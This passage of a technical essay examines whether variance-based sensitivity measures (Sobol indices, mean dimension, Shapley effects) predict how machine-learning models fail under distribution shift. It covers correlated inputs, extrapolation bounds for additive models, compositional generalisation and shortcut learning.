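| Uniform, $-\pi$ to $\pi$ | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0 | 0.24 | 1.24 |
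| Standard normal | 0.10 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.06 | 1.06 |
| Uniform, $0$ to $\pi$ | 0.08 | 0.59 | 0.26 | 0.06 | 1.06 |

The paper reports 1.05 for the last mean dimension, but its variances give 1.06. In this function, $x_3$ appears only in a product with $\sin x_1$. Over the full range, $\sin x_1$ averages to zero, so $x_3$ has no effect of its own. From $0$ to $\pi$, $\sin x_1$ is never negative, and $x_3$ alone has a larger effect than $x_1$ alone.

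### How much an index can move

Several distributions are often plausible for the same input. Borgonovo and colleagues mention that within ten years researchers assigned nineteen different distributions to climate sensitivity (how much the planet warms when carbon dioxide doubles). They also cite a study of a crop model in which uncertainty about the distributions changed which variables were most important in 22% of cases.

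One of Borgonovo and colleagues' two approaches is to compute the indices under every plausible distribution and accept only the conclusions that hold under all of them. An input then ranks first only if its lowest first-order index is above the highest index of every other input. For the Ishigami function, $x_2$ meets this condition, since its lowest index is 0.44 and no other input has an index above 0.31. They also call $x_3$ the least important input under every distribution, but their figures contradict this, because $x_3$ outranks $x_1$ under the third distribution.

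The other approach gives each distribution a weight and mixes them. The output variance is then the weighted average of the separate decompositions plus the variance of the mean output across distributions. With equal weights, the Ishigami function has a total variance of 11.44, of which 1.03 comes from the changing mean and is not attributed to any input or combination of inputs. Mixing also makes the inputs dependent, even if they are independent under each distribution. If one distribution makes both inputs high and another makes both low, a high value of one input makes a high value of the other more likely. Inputs in training data pooled from several places can become correlated in the same way.

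Both approaches require a list of distributions. In *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty*, Hart and Gremaud (2018) instead search for the small change in the distribution that moves an index the most. They differentiate the total index with respect to the input density, which gives the effect of adding a little probability anywhere in the input space. To apply this, they calculate the indices as usual and store the model outputs. A regression tree then divides the input space into boxes containing at least 50 sampled points each. In each box, the sign of the derivative shows whether extra probability would raise or lower the index, and they shift the density accordingly, by no more than its smallest value in the box, so that it never becomes negative. Reweighting the stored outputs gives the new indices without further model runs. They limit the change in density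 so that the sampling error, relative to the index, grows by no more than half.

If even this worst case barely changes the indices, one can rely on them. If all the indices shrink but keep their proportions, the ranking is reliable and the sizes are not. An index that rises from near zero is a warning against discarding that input. (Perturbed-law indices apply a similar idea to the probability of failure.)

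An index can also look stable because the search hardly changed the input distribution. Hart and Gremaud tested the method on the Lorenz system, a simple model of atmospheric convection, with six uncertain parameters. When they gave one parameter a skewed distribution, every index looked stable. The regression tree had never split on that parameter, so every box included a region where the density was close to zero, which allowed almost no change to the distribution. They had to divide the boxes differently to allow larger changes.

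### Inputs outside the training data

Reweighting can't add probability where there are no samples. Hart and Gremaud assume a density that is positive throughout a bounded box, and their calculation uses nothing outside it. The main objection to using Sobol indices to predict failure is that they depend only on the function's values on the support of the input distribution. Two models that agree on the training support therefore have identical indices there, even if they differ elsewhere.

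Suppose two models predict electricity use from temperature, and the training data range from $-5$ to $30$ °C. The models agree over that range, but at 38 °C one predicts high electricity use from air conditioning and the other predicts zero use. Any statistic computed from their outputs on the training support is the same for both, including their sensitivity indices and their accuracy on held-out data. So version (a) cannot hold for all functions when the shift leaves the training support. It could still hold for the models that training tends to produce, but showing that takes experiments or further assumptions.

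The objection also applies when the training data lack some combinations of input values. Suppose two sensors give readings $x_1$ and $x_2$, each $+1$ or $-1$, that always agreed during training. The models $x_1$, $x_2$, $(x_1+x_2)/2$ and $x_1+100(1-x_1x_2)$ give identical outputs on those data. If one sensor breaks and the readings disagree, the last model outputs $x_1+200$.

We could instead compute the indices on a distribution other than the training one. If the two sensors vary as independent fair coins, the first three models have a mean dimension of 1, while the interaction accounts for 99.99% of the variance of the fourth. The wider distribution thus reveals a dependence on the interaction that could make the fourth model fail under shift.

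However, some independently drawn inputs may never occur in practice. For example, Hoyt and Owen fed their digit network independently drawn pixels, which don't form realistic digits. They considered it most relevant to draw each pixel from images of a given digit, but added that ways around the independence assumption would be valuable. Some researchers deliberately use unrealistic inputs, as in *The twin peaks of learning neural networks* (2024), which measures mean dimension with random $\pm1$ inputs.

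A model's strange response to an impossible input, such as snow at 35 °C, may do no harm. But a combination that is only missing from the data, such as a night worker who is at home at noon, may well occur later. Someone who knows the application has to decide which combinations are impossible and which are only missing.

A companion paper, *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty* (Hart and Gremaud, 2018), suggests a compromise in which each input has a wide range with more of the probability near its expected value, and then checking how the indices respond to changes in these distributions. This keeps most test inputs in familiar ranges, but it still treats the inputs as independent, so unfamiliar combinations remain.

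### What goes wrong with correlated inputs

Correlation can make the indices misleading even when every combination of inputs is possible. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ again be fair coins that agree nine times in ten, which gives them a correlation of 0.8, and take the model $f=x_1$. The output can be predicted fairly well from $x_2$, because the output's average given $x_2$ is $0.8x_2$. The first-order index of $x_2$ is therefore $0.8^2=0.64$, even though the model doesn't use $x_2$.

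| Measure for $f=x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 1 | 0.64 | 1.64 |
| Total index | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| Shapley effect | 0.68 | 0.32 | 1 |
| Share in Hooker's decomposition | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With independent inputs, first-order indices add up to at most 1 and total indices to at least 1. Here the first-order indices add up to more than 1 and the total indices to less than 1, so the sum of the total indices can't be a mean dimension, which is never below 1. We can still compute Sobol indices for dependent inputs, but as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains, we can no longer interpret them as percentages of the variance.

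The total index still has one useful meaning when inputs are correlated. Hart and Gremaud point out that it equals the relative squared error of the best approximation that doesn't use the input. In the example, the best substitute for $x_1$ is $0.8x_2$, with an error of 0.36. Total indices tend to shrink as correlations grow, because other inputs become better substitutes. In a linear example with three equally correlated normal inputs, Hart and Gremaud found that all three indices fell but stayed in the same proportion to one another.

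The result also depends on how one fills in the inputs that are not held fixed. Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, distinguish three choices:

- The baseline choice sets the other inputs to fixed reference values.
- The marginal choice averages over the other inputs' usual distribution, ignoring the values of the inputs held fixed.
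- The conditional choice averages over the values that the other inputs tend to take alongside the fixed ones.

The conditional choice can make an additive model appear to contain an interaction. For $f=x_1+x_2$ with the same correlated coins, if we know only that $x_1=+1$, the average output is 1 with a baseline of zero or with the marginal choice. With the conditional choice it is 1.8, because $x_2$ is probably $+1$ as well. The one-variable effects are then $1.8x_1$ and $1.8x_2$. Their sum does not equal $f$, so the decomposition includes an "interaction" of $-0.8(x_1+x_2)$ to correct it. Fumagalli and colleagues derive the same result for linear functions of two correlated normal inputs.

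The marginal choice avoids this false interaction by ignoring the dependence between inputs, but it runs the model on combinations that are rare or absent in the data. It seems better for version (a) because it measures how the model responds to combinations of inputs, not what one input lets us infer about another. Neither the marginal nor the conditional choice restores the variance identity, because the terms can be correlated.

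### Decompositions for dependent inputs

Giles Hooker's generalised functional ANOVA of 2007 redefines the terms as those whose sum best fits the function, subject to the constraint that each term is uncorrelated with every function of any smaller subset of its inputs. So the term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ together can't contain anything that either input could account for alone. For $x_1+x_2$ this gives the terms $x_1$ and $x_2$ and no interaction, whatever the correlation. For the earlier example $x_1+x_1x_2$, the interaction becomes $x_1x_2-0.8$, and its share of the variance falls from 50% to about 26%.

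However, some cross-products remain, because the constraint doesn't apply to pairs of terms like $x_1$ and $x_2$, where neither uses a subset of the other's inputs. With the correlated coins, $x_1+x_2$ has a variance of 3.6, of which 2 comes from the terms' own variances and 1.6 from their covariance. One way to divide this total is to credit each term with its covariance with the whole output. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls these covariances the best existing alternative for correlated inputs. They add up to the total variance, but they can be negative. For $2x_1-x_2$, the second term gets $-0.6$ out of a total of 1.8, a share of minus one third, which is hard to interpret.

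Until recently, the generalised terms had no explicit formula. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2025) gives one for two-valued inputs. It divides each product from the Fourier expansion by the probability of the corresponding combination of input values, up to a scaling factor. A follow-up, *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026), does the same for continuous inputs. In the follow-up's tests, the terms for single inputs and pairs often captured most of a model's variance.

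Dividing by a probability makes rare combinations very influential. For the coins that agree nine times in ten, the function for the pair is about 0.56 when they agree and $-5$ when they disagree. As disagreement becomes rarer, the value for disagreement grows in magnitude without limit, and the estimate depends on fewer and fewer observations.

If a combination of input values never occurs, as in the support objection, the decomposition is no longer unique. For the two sensors that always agree, we could write the same output as $x_1$, as $x_2$ or as their average, and nothing in the data favours one over another. Ferrere and colleagues regard this case as arguably the most common in practice. It arises whenever several yes/no inputs encode a category, since exactly one of them can be "yes", and also in small data sets, because 30 yes/no features have about a billion possible combinations.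 They add a penalty that favours simple decompositions, which they describe as a heuristic. The interaction orders then depend partly on the penalty.

### Shapley effects

Shapley effects are Shapley values with variance as the payoff, so they divide the variance among single inputs instead of among terms. The payoff for a set of inputs is the variance they explain, which is the variance of the average output given those inputs. For $f=x_1$ with the correlated coins, $x_2$ explains 0.64 if we add it first and nothing more if we add it after $x_1$, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32.

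Shapley effects are never negative and sum to 1 after dividing by the output variance. *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (Iooss, 2017) presents them as a way to divide among a group of inputs what they contribute through correlation and interaction together. This sharing makes them less suited to predicting failures, because an input the model never uses can receive 32% of the variance, even though a fault in that input alone would leave the output unchanged. Each effect also combines correlation and interaction in one number, so we can't recover the variance by interaction order from it.

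Some software uses a shortcut that splits each ANOVA term's variance equally among its inputs. For $x_1+x_1x_2$ with independent coins, this gives 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.25 for $x_2$. The shortcut relies on the variance identity, which requires independent inputs. Bennett uses the shortcut in *ShapleyX* and describes the resulting effects as suitable for correlated inputs, but leaves modelling dependence directly to future work.

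*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) measures the statistical dependence between inputs and output instead of variance shares, and does not require the inputs to be independent.

One can also transform the inputs, as Hahn and colleagues did when they replaced pixels with principal components, but this can change the interaction order. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated normal variables with equal variances. Their principal components are, up to scale, the sum $s=x_1+x_2$ and the difference $t=x_1-x_2$, which are independent. Because $x_1x_2=(s^2-t^2)/4$, the product of the original inputs is additive in the new ones. A network's mean dimension over principal components is therefore weak evidence of how it combines individual pixels.

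### Using ranges instead of distributions

Interval methods need only a lower and an upper limit for each input. Ochnio and de Angelis (2025), in *Subinterval Sensitivity for High Dimensional Models*, cut one input's range into thin slices and find the range of possible outputs for each slice, with every other input free to vary. If fixing the input more precisely narrows the output a lot, the input is important. With $w_n$ for the width of slice $n$, $r_n$ for the output range over that slice, and $w$ and $r$ for the full ranges, the index is

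$$1-\frac{\sum_n w_n r_n}{w\,r}.$$

The index is 0 if slicing an input's range doesn't narrow the output's range, and approaches 1 if each slice nearly determines the output. For $x_1+x_1x_2$ with both inputs between $-1$ and $1$, very thin slices give 0.75 for $x_1$ and 0.5 for $x_2$. The index doesn't use probabilities, but it still depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. If $x_2$ runs only from $0$ to $1$, its index falls to 0.25.

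Ochnio and de Angelis tested the method on a small network trained to reproduce a cubic curve, treating its 16 weights and biases as the uncertain inputs. The method needed 800 interval evaluations and took about half as long as computing the total Sobol indices, which needed at least 8,192 model evaluations. The two methods mostly agreed on which parameters mattered most. Both gave an index of zero to the parameters of an extra unit that had no effect on the output.

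This test was on the network's parameters. Interval arithmetic is harder to use on the network's data inputs, because each one feeds into every unit of the first layer and so appears many times in the network's formula. The method treats each appearance as if it could vary separately. For example, it gives $x-x$ a range from $-1$ to $1$ when $x$ lies between $0$ and $1$. It also needs access to the network's internals. When Ochnio and de Angelis estimated the output ranges by sampling instead, parameters with no effect appeared to matter, and they advise against this version for more than five inputs. The ranges also allow every combination of values, so the method includes inputs that could never occur, just as independent sampling does.

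## When does theory say that models with few interactions extrapolate?

Version (a), the claim that models relying on high-order terms fail more under shift, has a short piece of algebra in its favour. Let $f$ be the model and $g$ the function that gives the correct answers, and suppose that both are sums of terms with at most $k$ inputs each. Their difference $h=f-g$ is then also a sum of such terms, and

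$$h(x)^2=\sum_{|u|\le k}\ \sum_{|v|\le k}h_u(x_u)\,h_v(x_v).$$

Each product on the right involves at most $2k$ inputs, so its average depends only on the joint distribution of those inputs. The model's mean squared error is the sum of these averages, so it is the same under any two distributions that give every set of $2k$ inputs the same joint distribution, however much they differ otherwise. This holds even if the inputs are dependent.

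When the model and the target are both additive, the mean squared error depends only on the joint distribution of each pair of inputs. Suppose three fair coins, each coded as ±1, are independent in the training data, but in later data $x_3$ always equals $x_1x_2$. Any two of the coins are still independent, so the additive model's error doesn't change. The error can change if the model has pairwise terms. For example, if the target is $x_3$ and the model is $x_1x_2$, the mean squared error falls from 2 to 0. It would rise to 4 if $x_3$ always equaled $-x_1x_2$ instead.

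Specifying a distribution over 20 two-valued inputs takes 1,048,575 numbers. The model's error depends on 210 of them if the model and target are both additive, on 6,195 if both have interactions between at most two inputs, and on 60,459 if both have interactions among at most three. In this sense, low-order models are vulnerable to fewer kinds of shift.

Whether a model extrapolates depends on the target as well as the model. If the target has an interaction, an additive model's error includes it and can then depend on the joint distribution of more than two inputs.

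The argument also fails for error rates. Suppose the correct label is the majority vote of three coins, the sign of $x_1+x_2+x_3$, and a classifier always answers $+1$. The sum and the constant 1 are both additive, and the mean squared difference between them is 4 whether the coins are independent or $x_3=x_1x_2$. But the error rate is 50% when the coins are independent and 75% when $x_3=x_1x_2$.

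Fewer kinds of shift do not necessarily mean smaller losses, because a change in one pair of inputs can be enough to ruin an additive model. Finding the size of the loss takes a separate calculation.

### How much an additive model can lose

Dong and Ma bound the loss under joint shift. Their example is a model that predicts lightning storms from readings such as temperature and rainfall. The model is trained on the west coast of the United States and used on the east coast. Both coasts have a similar range of temperatures, but the rainy season coincides with cold winter weather much more on the west coast than on the east coast.

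Their result for normally distributed features comes down to two inequalities. Write the error of an additive model with $d$ features as $h=\sum_j h_j(x_j)$, where each $h_j$ averages to zero. In the new data, the worst case is that the separate errors all line up:

$$\mathbb{E}_Q(h^2)\le d\sum_j\mathbb{E}_Q(h_j^2)=d\sum_j\mathbb{E}_P(h_j^2).$$

The equality holds because each feature keeps its own distribution. In the training data, the danger is that the separate errors cancel, which would make the model look better than it is. The second inequality limits how far they can cancel:

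$$\mathbb{E}_P(h^2)\ge\lambda\sum_j\mathbb{E}_P(h_j^2),$$

where $\lambda$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the features' correlation matrix. It is 1 when the features are uncorrelated and 0 when one feature is an exact linear combination of the others. Together the inequalities show that the mean squared error grows by a factor of at most $d/\lambda$.

For two features with correlation $r$, $\lambda=1-|r|$, so the factor is at most 2 with no correlation, 10 with a correlation of 0.8, and 200 with 0.99. The error can grow this much. For example, if two standardised features have a correlation of 0.8 and the model's error is $x_1-x_2$, the mean squared error is 0.4. If $x_2$ always equals $-x_1$ after the shift, the mean squared error is 4, which is 10 times as large.

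The second inequality requires each pair of features to have a joint normal distribution in the training data. Without joint normality, low correlation does not guarantee extrapolation. For example, if $x_1$ is symmetric around zero and $x_2=x_1^2$, the two are uncorrelated and $\lambda=1$. Yet the additive function $x_1^2-x_2$ is zero throughout the training data and could take any value under a shifted distribution.

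For two features with a limited number of values, Dong and Ma use a condition on the table of combinations instead. Suppose electricity use is additive in the hour and in whether anyone is at home, and the training data give these averages in kilowatts:

| | Nobody home | Someone home |
|---|---|---|
| Noon | 0.2 | never seen |
| Evening | 0.3 | 1.0 |

Being at home adds 0.7 in the evening, so it must also add 0.7 at noon, which makes the missing value 0.9. In a larger table, we can fill in every gap by repeating this step, unless the rows and columns split into separate blocks with no observations outside them. The bound gets worse as the observations linking different parts of the table become rarer. The single-feature distributions can also shift slightly. If some value becomes twice as common, the bound at most doubles, but if the value is new, the bound is infinite.

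All this assumes that an additive function describes the target well in both the old and new data. If the error can grow tenfold, Dong and Ma's upper bound on the error is 40 times the training error plus 84 times the error of an additive function that fits an equal mix of old and new data. These are worst-case multipliers, but even a small interaction in the target could make the bound too large to be useful.

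Another of their results allows any interactions within each of two groups of normally distributed features, provided that the model is additive across the groups and each group's joint distribution stays the same. A ten-way interaction among weather readings in one group would then not prevent extrapolation, as long as the readings kept varying together as before. This is awkward for version (a), because variance by interaction order doesn't distinguish interactions within a stable group from those between groups whose relation is changing.

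Dong and Ma also ran a simulation with an additive target. They compared a sum of two small networks, one for each group of features, with a single network that took all the features and could represent everything the sum could. The mean squared errors on familiar data were almost equal, at 0.00100 for the sum and 0.00105 for the single network. On shifted data they were 0.00118 and 0.01235. Version (a) calls for this kind of comparison, but the additive target suited the additive model.

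Dong and Ma show that unrestricted networks have no such guarantee by constructing a two-layer network that is zero on all the training data and has an arbitrarily high bump elsewhere. Training may never produce such a network, since it tends to lead to functions of low degree.

### When the training data cannot tell models apart

Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be fair coins with values $\pm 1$ that, like the two sensors earlier, always agree in the training data but are independent after the shift. If the target is $x_1x_2$, the constant 1 fits the training data perfectly. If the target is $x_1+x_2$, the model $2x_1$ also fits perfectly. In both cases the squared error is $2-2x_1x_2$, which is 0 when the coins agree and 4 when they disagree. Its mean therefore rises from 0 in training to 2 after the shift.

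The second case involves only additive functions, and neither coin's own distribution changes. Extrapolation fails because the coins have a correlation of 1, so $\lambda=0$ and the table of combinations splits into two blocks. With more varied data, such as coins that disagree one time in ten, an additive model could learn $x_1+x_2$ exactly. For $x_1x_2$, however, the best additive model on the same data would be the constant 0.8, and its mean squared error would rise from 0.36 to 1.64 once the coins were independent.

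A perfect fit to the training data doesn't show that the target is additive, either. Suppose the training data contain every combination except both coins at $-1$. The additive model $x_1+x_2-1$ then matches $x_1x_2$ on all the training data, but it predicts $-3$ for the missing combination, where the correct answer is $1$.

### Interactions that still extrapolate

The function $e^{x_1+\dots+x_d}$ has interactions of every order, but its logarithm is additive. Someone who knew to take logarithms could extrapolate it as easily as a sum. Several recent results similarly assume that the inputs combine simply at some stage before the output.

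*Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2024) applies the idea to classification, which Dong and Ma left open. One example uses photographs of waterbirds and landbirds against water or land, with no waterbirds on land in the training data. Mahajan and colleagues assume that the logarithm of a picture's probability is, up to a constant, the sum of a contribution from the bird and one from the background. The missing combination then follows from the other three by the same arithmetic as the missing electricity value. This would be impossible if the training data had only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land, as with the coins that always agree. Mahajan and colleagues prove exactly which combinations can be inferred for any number of attributes. The number that can be inferred grows quickly with the number of combinations in the training data.

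*Extrapolation Guarantees for Perturbation Modeling Under the Additive Latent Shift Assumption* (von Kügelgen, Ketterer and colleagues, 2025) assumes that switching off a gene shifts a cell's hidden state by a fixed amount, that these shifts add up, and that an unknown nonlinear function turns the hidden state into measurements. If the hidden state is normally distributed and the training experiments are varied enough, the method can predict the effect of any new combination of switched-off genes whose description is a linear combination of the descriptions of those already tried. It can't predict the effect of switching off a gene that no experiment has switched off, even if that gene's shift is the sum of two known shifts. On real gene data, the method did no better than a linear version of it.

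Brady, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction Asymmetry*, allow parts of a scene to interact, as when a cylinder is reflected in a cube, provided the interaction is simpler than those within each part. Their "order" counts derivatives. A model with interactions of at most first order is additive across the parts, while one with interactions of at most second order can include $x_1x_2$ but not $x_1^2x_2$, although both terms have an interaction order of two or less. They prove that such models extrapolate to new combinations of parts for orders up to two, and conjecture the same for higher orders. Kong, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Learning by Analogy*, also go beyond additive effects, by breaking concepts into simpler ones that can recombine in similar contexts.

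### Interactions from one input at a time

Many experiments vary one thing at a time, for example by giving cells one drug but never two together. Such data seem to contain nothing about interactions. The product $x_1x_2$ is zero whenever either input is zero, so $x_1+x_2$ and $x_1+x_2+100x_1x_2$ fit equally well. Šola, Shen and Bühlmann (2026), in *Distributional Extrapolation for Interactions*, get round this with a method called DExtrI, which uses the random noise in the data. Their model of the output is

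$$Y=\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_k g_k\big(\beta_k^\top x+h_k(\varepsilon)\big).$$

Each $f_j$ is the effect of a single input. Each $g_k$ is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of inputs plus noise. The noise is a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$ rescaled by $h_k$. It passes through $g_k$ together with the inputs, whereas most regression models add noise at the end.

Suppose $Y=e^{x_1+x_2+\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is noise with median zero. When both inputs are 0, the output varies only because of $\varepsilon$, and its distribution reveals the shape of the exponential well beyond the range of the inputs. Raising either input to 1 shifts every quantile of the output as if $\varepsilon$ had increased by 1. To predict the output when both inputs are 1, we add the two shifts and then apply the exponential. The median output is 1 when both inputs are 0 and about 2.72 when only one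 of them is 1, so the predicted median when both are 1 is $e^2\approx7.39$. An additive model would predict $2.72+2.72-1=4.44$.

The data alone don't justify this prediction. The rule $Y=(e^{x_1}+e^{x_2}-1)e^{\varepsilon}$ gives exactly the same distribution of outputs whenever one of the inputs is zero, but its median with both inputs at 1 is 4.44. DExtrI excludes this rule by assumption. Its model requires every noisy term to combine at least two inputs, but when the rule is multiplied out, each of its noisy terms depends on at most one.

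The proof needs several more assumptions:

- The noise must be unbounded, and the interaction part of the output must always increase with it.
- Each $g_k$ must be a sum of exponentials multiplied by polynomials, but not just a polynomial.
- If there are several interaction terms, they must use different sets of inputs, and the rescaled noise must grow at a different rate in each.

Under these assumptions, the distribution of outputs with one active input determines the distribution for every combination of values within the ranges tested. The theorem doesn't cover a plain product such as $x_1x_2$, because the product can be written using polynomial functions of weighted sums. In practice, Šola and colleagues fit neural networks that don't enforce all the assumptions.

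DExtrI was tested on two collections of drug experiments. In the smaller one, the models were trained on 11,856 responses to single drugs and tested on 358,560 responses to combinations. DExtrI had a mean squared error of 1.05, where 1 is the variance of the training responses, compared with 1.68 for an additive network and 2.52 for an ordinary network. In the larger collection, the additive network did best, with an error of 0.73 against DExtrI's 0.82. DExtrI had the lowest error on seven of eight tasks of predicting how well a network would perform with untried combinations of settings, though the additive network's error was within 10% of DExtrI's on three of those seven.

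For six other data sets, including gas turbines and house prices, Šola and colleagues trained on rows in which at most one feature was far from its usual value, and tested on the rest. DExtrI had the lowest error on all six. With the smallest training sets, the additive network did worse than the ordinary one on five of the six. On the gas turbine data, the additive network's error was 47.0, against 7.5 for the ordinary network and 1.3 for DExtrI. This counts against a simple reading of version (a), although the networks were not matched for accuracy on familiar data.

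### What trained networks do with unseen combinations

Most networks have no built-in restriction on interactions, so their behaviour on new combinations depends on training. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) analyses this behaviour for kernel models, which approximate very wide networks. It assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many components they share. Such a model can fit any training data, but its prediction on a new input can only be a sum of values for the components and partial combinations that appeared in training. When inputs have two components, its predictions on unseen pairs are therefore additive, whatever interactions it learned in training.

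This rules out some tasks altogether. A kernel model can't learn that A is equivalent to C from being trained that A is equivalent to B and B to C. It can in principle learn a task in which a context determines which of two features matters, even for unseen pairs of features, if the training data contain each feature with each context. Biased training data can still make it fail at tasks it could learn, because it either partly memorises the examples or relies on a shortcut. Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same behaviour in image networks, including vision transformers, on tasks that an additive rule of this kind can solve.

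Transformers, the networks behind language models, can extrapolate further by reusing intermediate results. In *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) trained them on a two-step lookup. A random table turns $x_1$ and $x_2$ into a hidden value, and a second random table combines that value with $x_3$. If two pairs $(x_1,x_2)$ give the same outputs with the same values of $x_3$, a learner can treat the pairs as interchangeable and predict one from the other for new values of $x_3$. Accuracy on unseen combinations rose with the number of $x_3$ values that such pairs shared in the training data. For inputs that no chain of these substitutions could reach, accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%, however long the models trained. Training the models to write out the intermediate step reduced the amount of data they needed,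 but it did not fully solve tasks in which one variable affects the output by two routes.

Some models can appear to extrapolate because the test cases are equivalent to training cases. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences of operations such as sorting the letters of a string or keeping only its vowels. Models trained only on final outputs often handled unseen sequences, but mainly when these computed the same function as a sequence in the training data. Without these equivalents, accuracy dropped to nearly zero. Accuracy also fell as operations appeared in less familiar positions or next to less familiar neighbours, including for models trained on the intermediate steps.

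*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) argues that transformers have a more basic limit. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, they cannot represent certain compositional rules exactly. A transformer can match such a rule on a finite range of cases but must depart from it on infinitely many cases of greater complexity. This limit applies to shifts towards ever longer or more deeply nested inputs, and a model can still be right on every case up to a fixed size.

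In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) report that small transformers learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face, with the numbers given either directly or as the values of variables. The networks also handled combinations of variables and numbers that were missing from the training data, because they used the same internal addition module in both cases. Modular addition is a pure interaction. If the two numbers are independent and every value is equally likely, knowing one of them leaves all answers equally likely, so all the variance is at order two. By this measure, modular addition looks no safer than the product of two coins, but the networks extended it to new combinations.

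## Can a model with only simple feature effects still fail?

A model can fail badly even if it contains no interactions between features. Suppose a classifier sorts photographs of birds into waterbirds and landbirds, using only whether the background is water. In the training photographs, the background matches the correct label 95% of the time, so the classifier is right 95% of the time. A zoo then uses the classifier on its own photographs, in which most of the ducks are in dry pens and most of the landbirds are beside a pond. The background now matches the correct label only 5% of the time, so accuracy falls to 5%.

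Let $x_1$ be the background and $x_2$ the bird's shape, which determines the label, each coded as $\pm1$. The classifier's output is $x_1$, so its mean dimension is 1, the lowest possible value, before and after the shift. If half the photographs in each collection have a water background and half show waterbirds, neither feature's own distribution has changed. This is therefore a joint shift, the kind that low-order models seemed most likely to survive. Dong and Ma's bound for additive models still holds, but it is too large to rule out failure. At a correlation of 0.9, it allows the mean squared error to grow 20-fold, and here the error grows 19-fold, from 0.2 to 3.8.

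A classifier that used only $x_2$ would also have a mean dimension of 1, and it would be right on every photograph in both collections. The indices of the individual inputs differ between the two classifiers. Anyone who knows that a duck is still a duck on dry land would take an index of 1 for the background as a warning, but that knowledge has to come from outside the indices.

### Shortcuts in trained networks

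Researchers call this kind of dependence shortcut learning. A shortcut is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but stops doing so when the data change. Robert Geirhos and colleagues reported in 2018 that image networks rely more on texture than on shape, and in 2020 they described the general problem of shortcut learning. *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) connects shortcut learning with simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to fit their training data with simple functions. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* that this bias also helps, because it leads networks to learn general patterns instead of memorising the examples.

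Harshay Shah and colleagues produced an extreme case in 2020 by joining a handwritten digit to a photograph in every training image. One class had a 0 and a car, the other a 1 and a truck, so either half was enough to identify the class. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), every network they trained based its answer entirely on the digit. Swapping the photograph for another did not change the answer, and larger networks, ensembles and adversarial training did not fix the problem. According to the same paper, networks do generally learn something about the photographs, and this information can be found in the strongest components of their weights.

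*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) lists other shortcuts, including image backgrounds, rare words in text and clinical rules of thumb in medical data. It warns that average accuracy can be high while accuracy for some groups is unacceptably low. *SpurAudio* (2026) tests networks that learn to classify sounds from a few examples. Their accuracy was about ten percentage points lower when the background noise no longer went with the class. The gap was already clear in the network's first layer, and it was larger with five examples per class than with one.

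None of this shows that shortcuts have a low interaction order. Even recognising a 0 requires considering many pixels jointly, and researchers define simplicity in several ways. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) shows that measures based on how strongly the output responds to small changes can rate a simple function as complex because its outputs are large. Sobol indices avoid this problem because they are shares of variance, which don't change when the output is multiplied by a constant.

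### When the correct rule is the interaction

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves that a two-layer network can favor a shortcut of order one over a correct rule of order two. The network has $d$ inputs, each $\pm1$. The correct label is $-x_1x_2$, and a third input $x_3$ matches the label in all but a fraction $\lambda$ of the training examples. The correct rule has a mean dimension of 2 and works regardless of $x_3$, while the shortcut has a mean dimension of 1 and fails whenever $x_3$ stops matching the label. Treating less reliance on interactions as a sign of robustness would therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

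The network learns the shortcut first because $x_3$ predicts the label on its own, while $x_1$ and $x_2$ are each useless without the other. Its weights for both rules grow geometrically at first, but the initial push towards the correct rule is smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt d$. Once the shortcut classifies most examples confidently, those examples contribute almost nothing to further training, and the weights for the correct rule almost stop growing. With about as much data as the network would need to learn $-x_1x_2$ without the shortcut, accuracy tends to 1 on examples where $x_3$ matches the label and to 0 on the others as $d$ grows.

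The proof covers only extreme correlations, where $\lambda$ shrinks towards zero as the number of inputs grows. In simulations with 100 inputs, the shortcut dominated when $\lambda$ was 0.1. With more exceptions in the data, the network eventually learned the correct rule and classified both groups perfectly, although some of its neurons kept using the shortcut.

The features a model learns to rely on also depend on the amount of training data. Marty and colleagues treat training as compression, in which the best model minimises the total bits needed to describe it and correct its predictions. For example, a model based on colour might take 100 bits to describe and 0.5 bits per example to correct, while one based on shape might take 1,000 bits and 0.2 per example. The colour model would need fewer bits in total up to 3,000 examples, and the shape model would need fewer after that. A third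 model that memorises background patterns, taking 10,000 bits to describe and 0.1 per example to correct, would need fewer than the shape model beyond 90,000 examples.

To test this, they trained networks to judge whether a handwritten digit was below or above 5. Each image also had a colour and a small watermark that correlated with the label in training but would not do so reliably in new data. As the training set grew, networks relied first on colour, then on the digit's shape, and then on the watermark. The training set sizes at which they switched correlated with the predicted sizes at 0.976. With too little data, the network fails because its rule is too simple, and with a great deal, it fails because it has learned a complex rule that holds only in the training environments. Version (a) does not describe the first failure, but it does describe the second, at least if recognising the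 watermarks takes many pixels jointly.

### What networks assume about unseen inputs

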